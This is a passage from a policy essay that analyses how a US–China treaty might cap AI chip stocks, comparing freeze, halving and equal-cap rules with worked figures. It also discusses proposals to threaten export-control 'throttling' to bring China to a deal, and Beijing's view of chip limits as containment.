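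By this reasoning, a chip freeze fits the companies' stated aim fairly well but fits MIRI's much less, because MIRI wants AI to stop becoming more capable.

### Dividing a cap

Suppose that the United States has 100 units of AI chips and China has 20. The five largest American owners had 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and China had access to about 14%, so the ratio is realistic. Negotiators could choose among several rules:

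| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both stocks | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 |
| Cut both by half | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| Equal caps of 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 |
| Equal caps of 60 | 60 | 60 | 1 to 1 |
| Equal caps of 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 |
| Share the present 120 by size of economy | 72 | 48 | 3 to 2 |
| Let each add its present yearly chip output, for three years | 250 | 26 | About 10 to 1 |

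A freeze on chip stocks would favour the United States, because China would have to promise to stay at a fifth of the American level. Halving both countries' stocks would keep the same ratio. A freeze would still be the easiest rule to apply, since no one would have to destroy anything.

Equal caps favour China. Suppose the United States has 100 units of chips and China has 20. Under a cap of 20, the United States would have to give up 80 units and China none. Under a cap of 100, China could build 80 more, so a treaty meant to reduce the danger would allow the world's total to rise by two-thirds, from 120 to 200.

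If caps are tied to output, they depend on how the treaty defines it. The table assumes that China's economy is two-thirds the size of America's, which is about right at market exchange rates. If the negotiators adjusted for lower Chinese prices, China's economy would be larger than America's and China would get more than half of the total. Caps tied to chip output would widen the American lead. The last row assumes that American companies add 50 units a year and that Chinese factories add 4% of that, in line with Epoch's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. It ignores chips that fail. But TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so if the treaty assigned output to the country where the factory stands, much of the American allowance would go to Taiwan.

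Even the starting figure of 20 is disputable, because it includes rented and smuggled chips. If it covered only what Chinese companies own, the stocks would be about 100 and 7. China would want the higher figure under a freeze, because that figure would set how much it could keep, and the lower one under equal caps, because that would leave it more room to build. China would have to declare its smuggled chips to get credit for them.

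The terms each side would accept depend on what it expects to happen without a deal. Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of chips and doubles its stock every year, while China starts with 20 and triples its stock. After four years the United States has 1,600 units and China has 1,620. If the Chinese government believed this forecast, accepting a freeze would mean giving up its chance to catch up. If both stocks grew at the same rate, the ratio would stay at five to one with or without a freeze, so a freeze would not worsen China's relative position. McGuire thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which is about the worst combination for agreeing on a freeze.

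A compromise could let China build up in steps, each allowed only after successful inspections. But each step would either take chips away from the United States or increase the world's total. If China rose from 20 to 50 while the United States stayed at 100, the total would grow by a quarter. To hold the total at 120, the United States would have to come down to 70. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more launchers partly to offset American advantages elsewhere, and China could ask for a similar concession because American companies have better models.

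The MIRI draft puts the same training limits on everyone, which makes each country's share of chips less important. A country with more chips could run existing models for more users but could not train a bigger model. That would be easier for China to accept than a freeze in which the United States kept training on five times as many chips. Unlike a cap on chip numbers, however, it depends on inspectors being able to distinguish training from inference.

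Each country's share of the chips also matters less if the danger comes from any single large training run. China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents could do 280 training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, each taking 78 days. No division of the existing chips between the two countries would bring either close to having too few for such a run.

### Threatening to throttle China

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten what they call throttling to encourage China to accept a mutual deal. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests an exchange in which the United States holds back its restrictions if China agrees to slow down too.

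In the example where the United States starts with 100 units and China with 20, the threat of tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines makes the alternative to a deal worse for China. If the controls cut China's growth from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, it would have only about 101 units after four years, while the United States would have 1,600. A limit of 50 units for China and 100 for the United States would then look attractive to China, though it would have been a poor offer when China expected to draw level.

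If throttling would work as well as these figures indicate, the United States has less reason to offer a deal. To offer one, it would have to fear its own AI systems, or an accident in a race, enough to give up a sixteenfold lead. The companies' appeals in September show that some influential Americans are that worried. Trump's position is less clear, since he was reluctant to add new guardrails in September but announced joint ones in November.

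The threat may also be weaker than the example assumes. The H200 is the best chip China can buy under licence, but Bessent reports few Chinese orders for it while China builds up its own chip industry, so withholding it would put little pressure on China. Trump said at his November briefing that if the United States won't sell chips, China will make them itself. Controls on chipmaking machines and their maintenance would probably hurt more, but they need Dutch and Japanese cooperation, and China is working on replacements. The United States therefore has more to bargain with now than it is likely to have in the 2030s.

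### How a chip limit looks from Beijing

The argument against this strategy is that pressure on chips leads China to distrust any treaty about chips. Reuters reports that China sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance and argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. At the two governments' first AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

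The United States announced its rule against remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. He Weiwen, a senior fellow at a Beijing think tank, told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that Washington needed to take concrete steps to remove such sources of friction. Xi still met Trump and endorsed more communication on AI safety. But agreeing to talk requires little of China, whereas a chip limit would affect its whole AI industry.

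Beijing would have reason to see a freeze at 100 and 20 as containment, because China would be agreeing to preserve the American lead that export controls are meant to preserve, and to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. A treaty would be much harder to describe as containment if it set equal caps, or if it let Chinese inspectors count the chips in the largest American data centres, which no export rule has ever allowed.

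A treaty could also make some of the export controls unnecessary. If China had a cap of 50 units and inspectors could check it, every Nvidia chip it bought would use up part of its allowance. The United States could then sell chips to China without raising the total China was allowed to own, although it would probably keep its controls on chipmaking machines in case China left the treaty. In 2024, American officials refused to loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments, but a verified cap would give them more in return than those commitments.

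A threat can produce a deal only if China believes that the pressure will ease once it signs. Bills in Congress could make that harder to promise. If the AI Overwatch Act passes with its ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, Trump presumably could not offer those chips in a negotiation before mid-2028 unless Congress changed the law.
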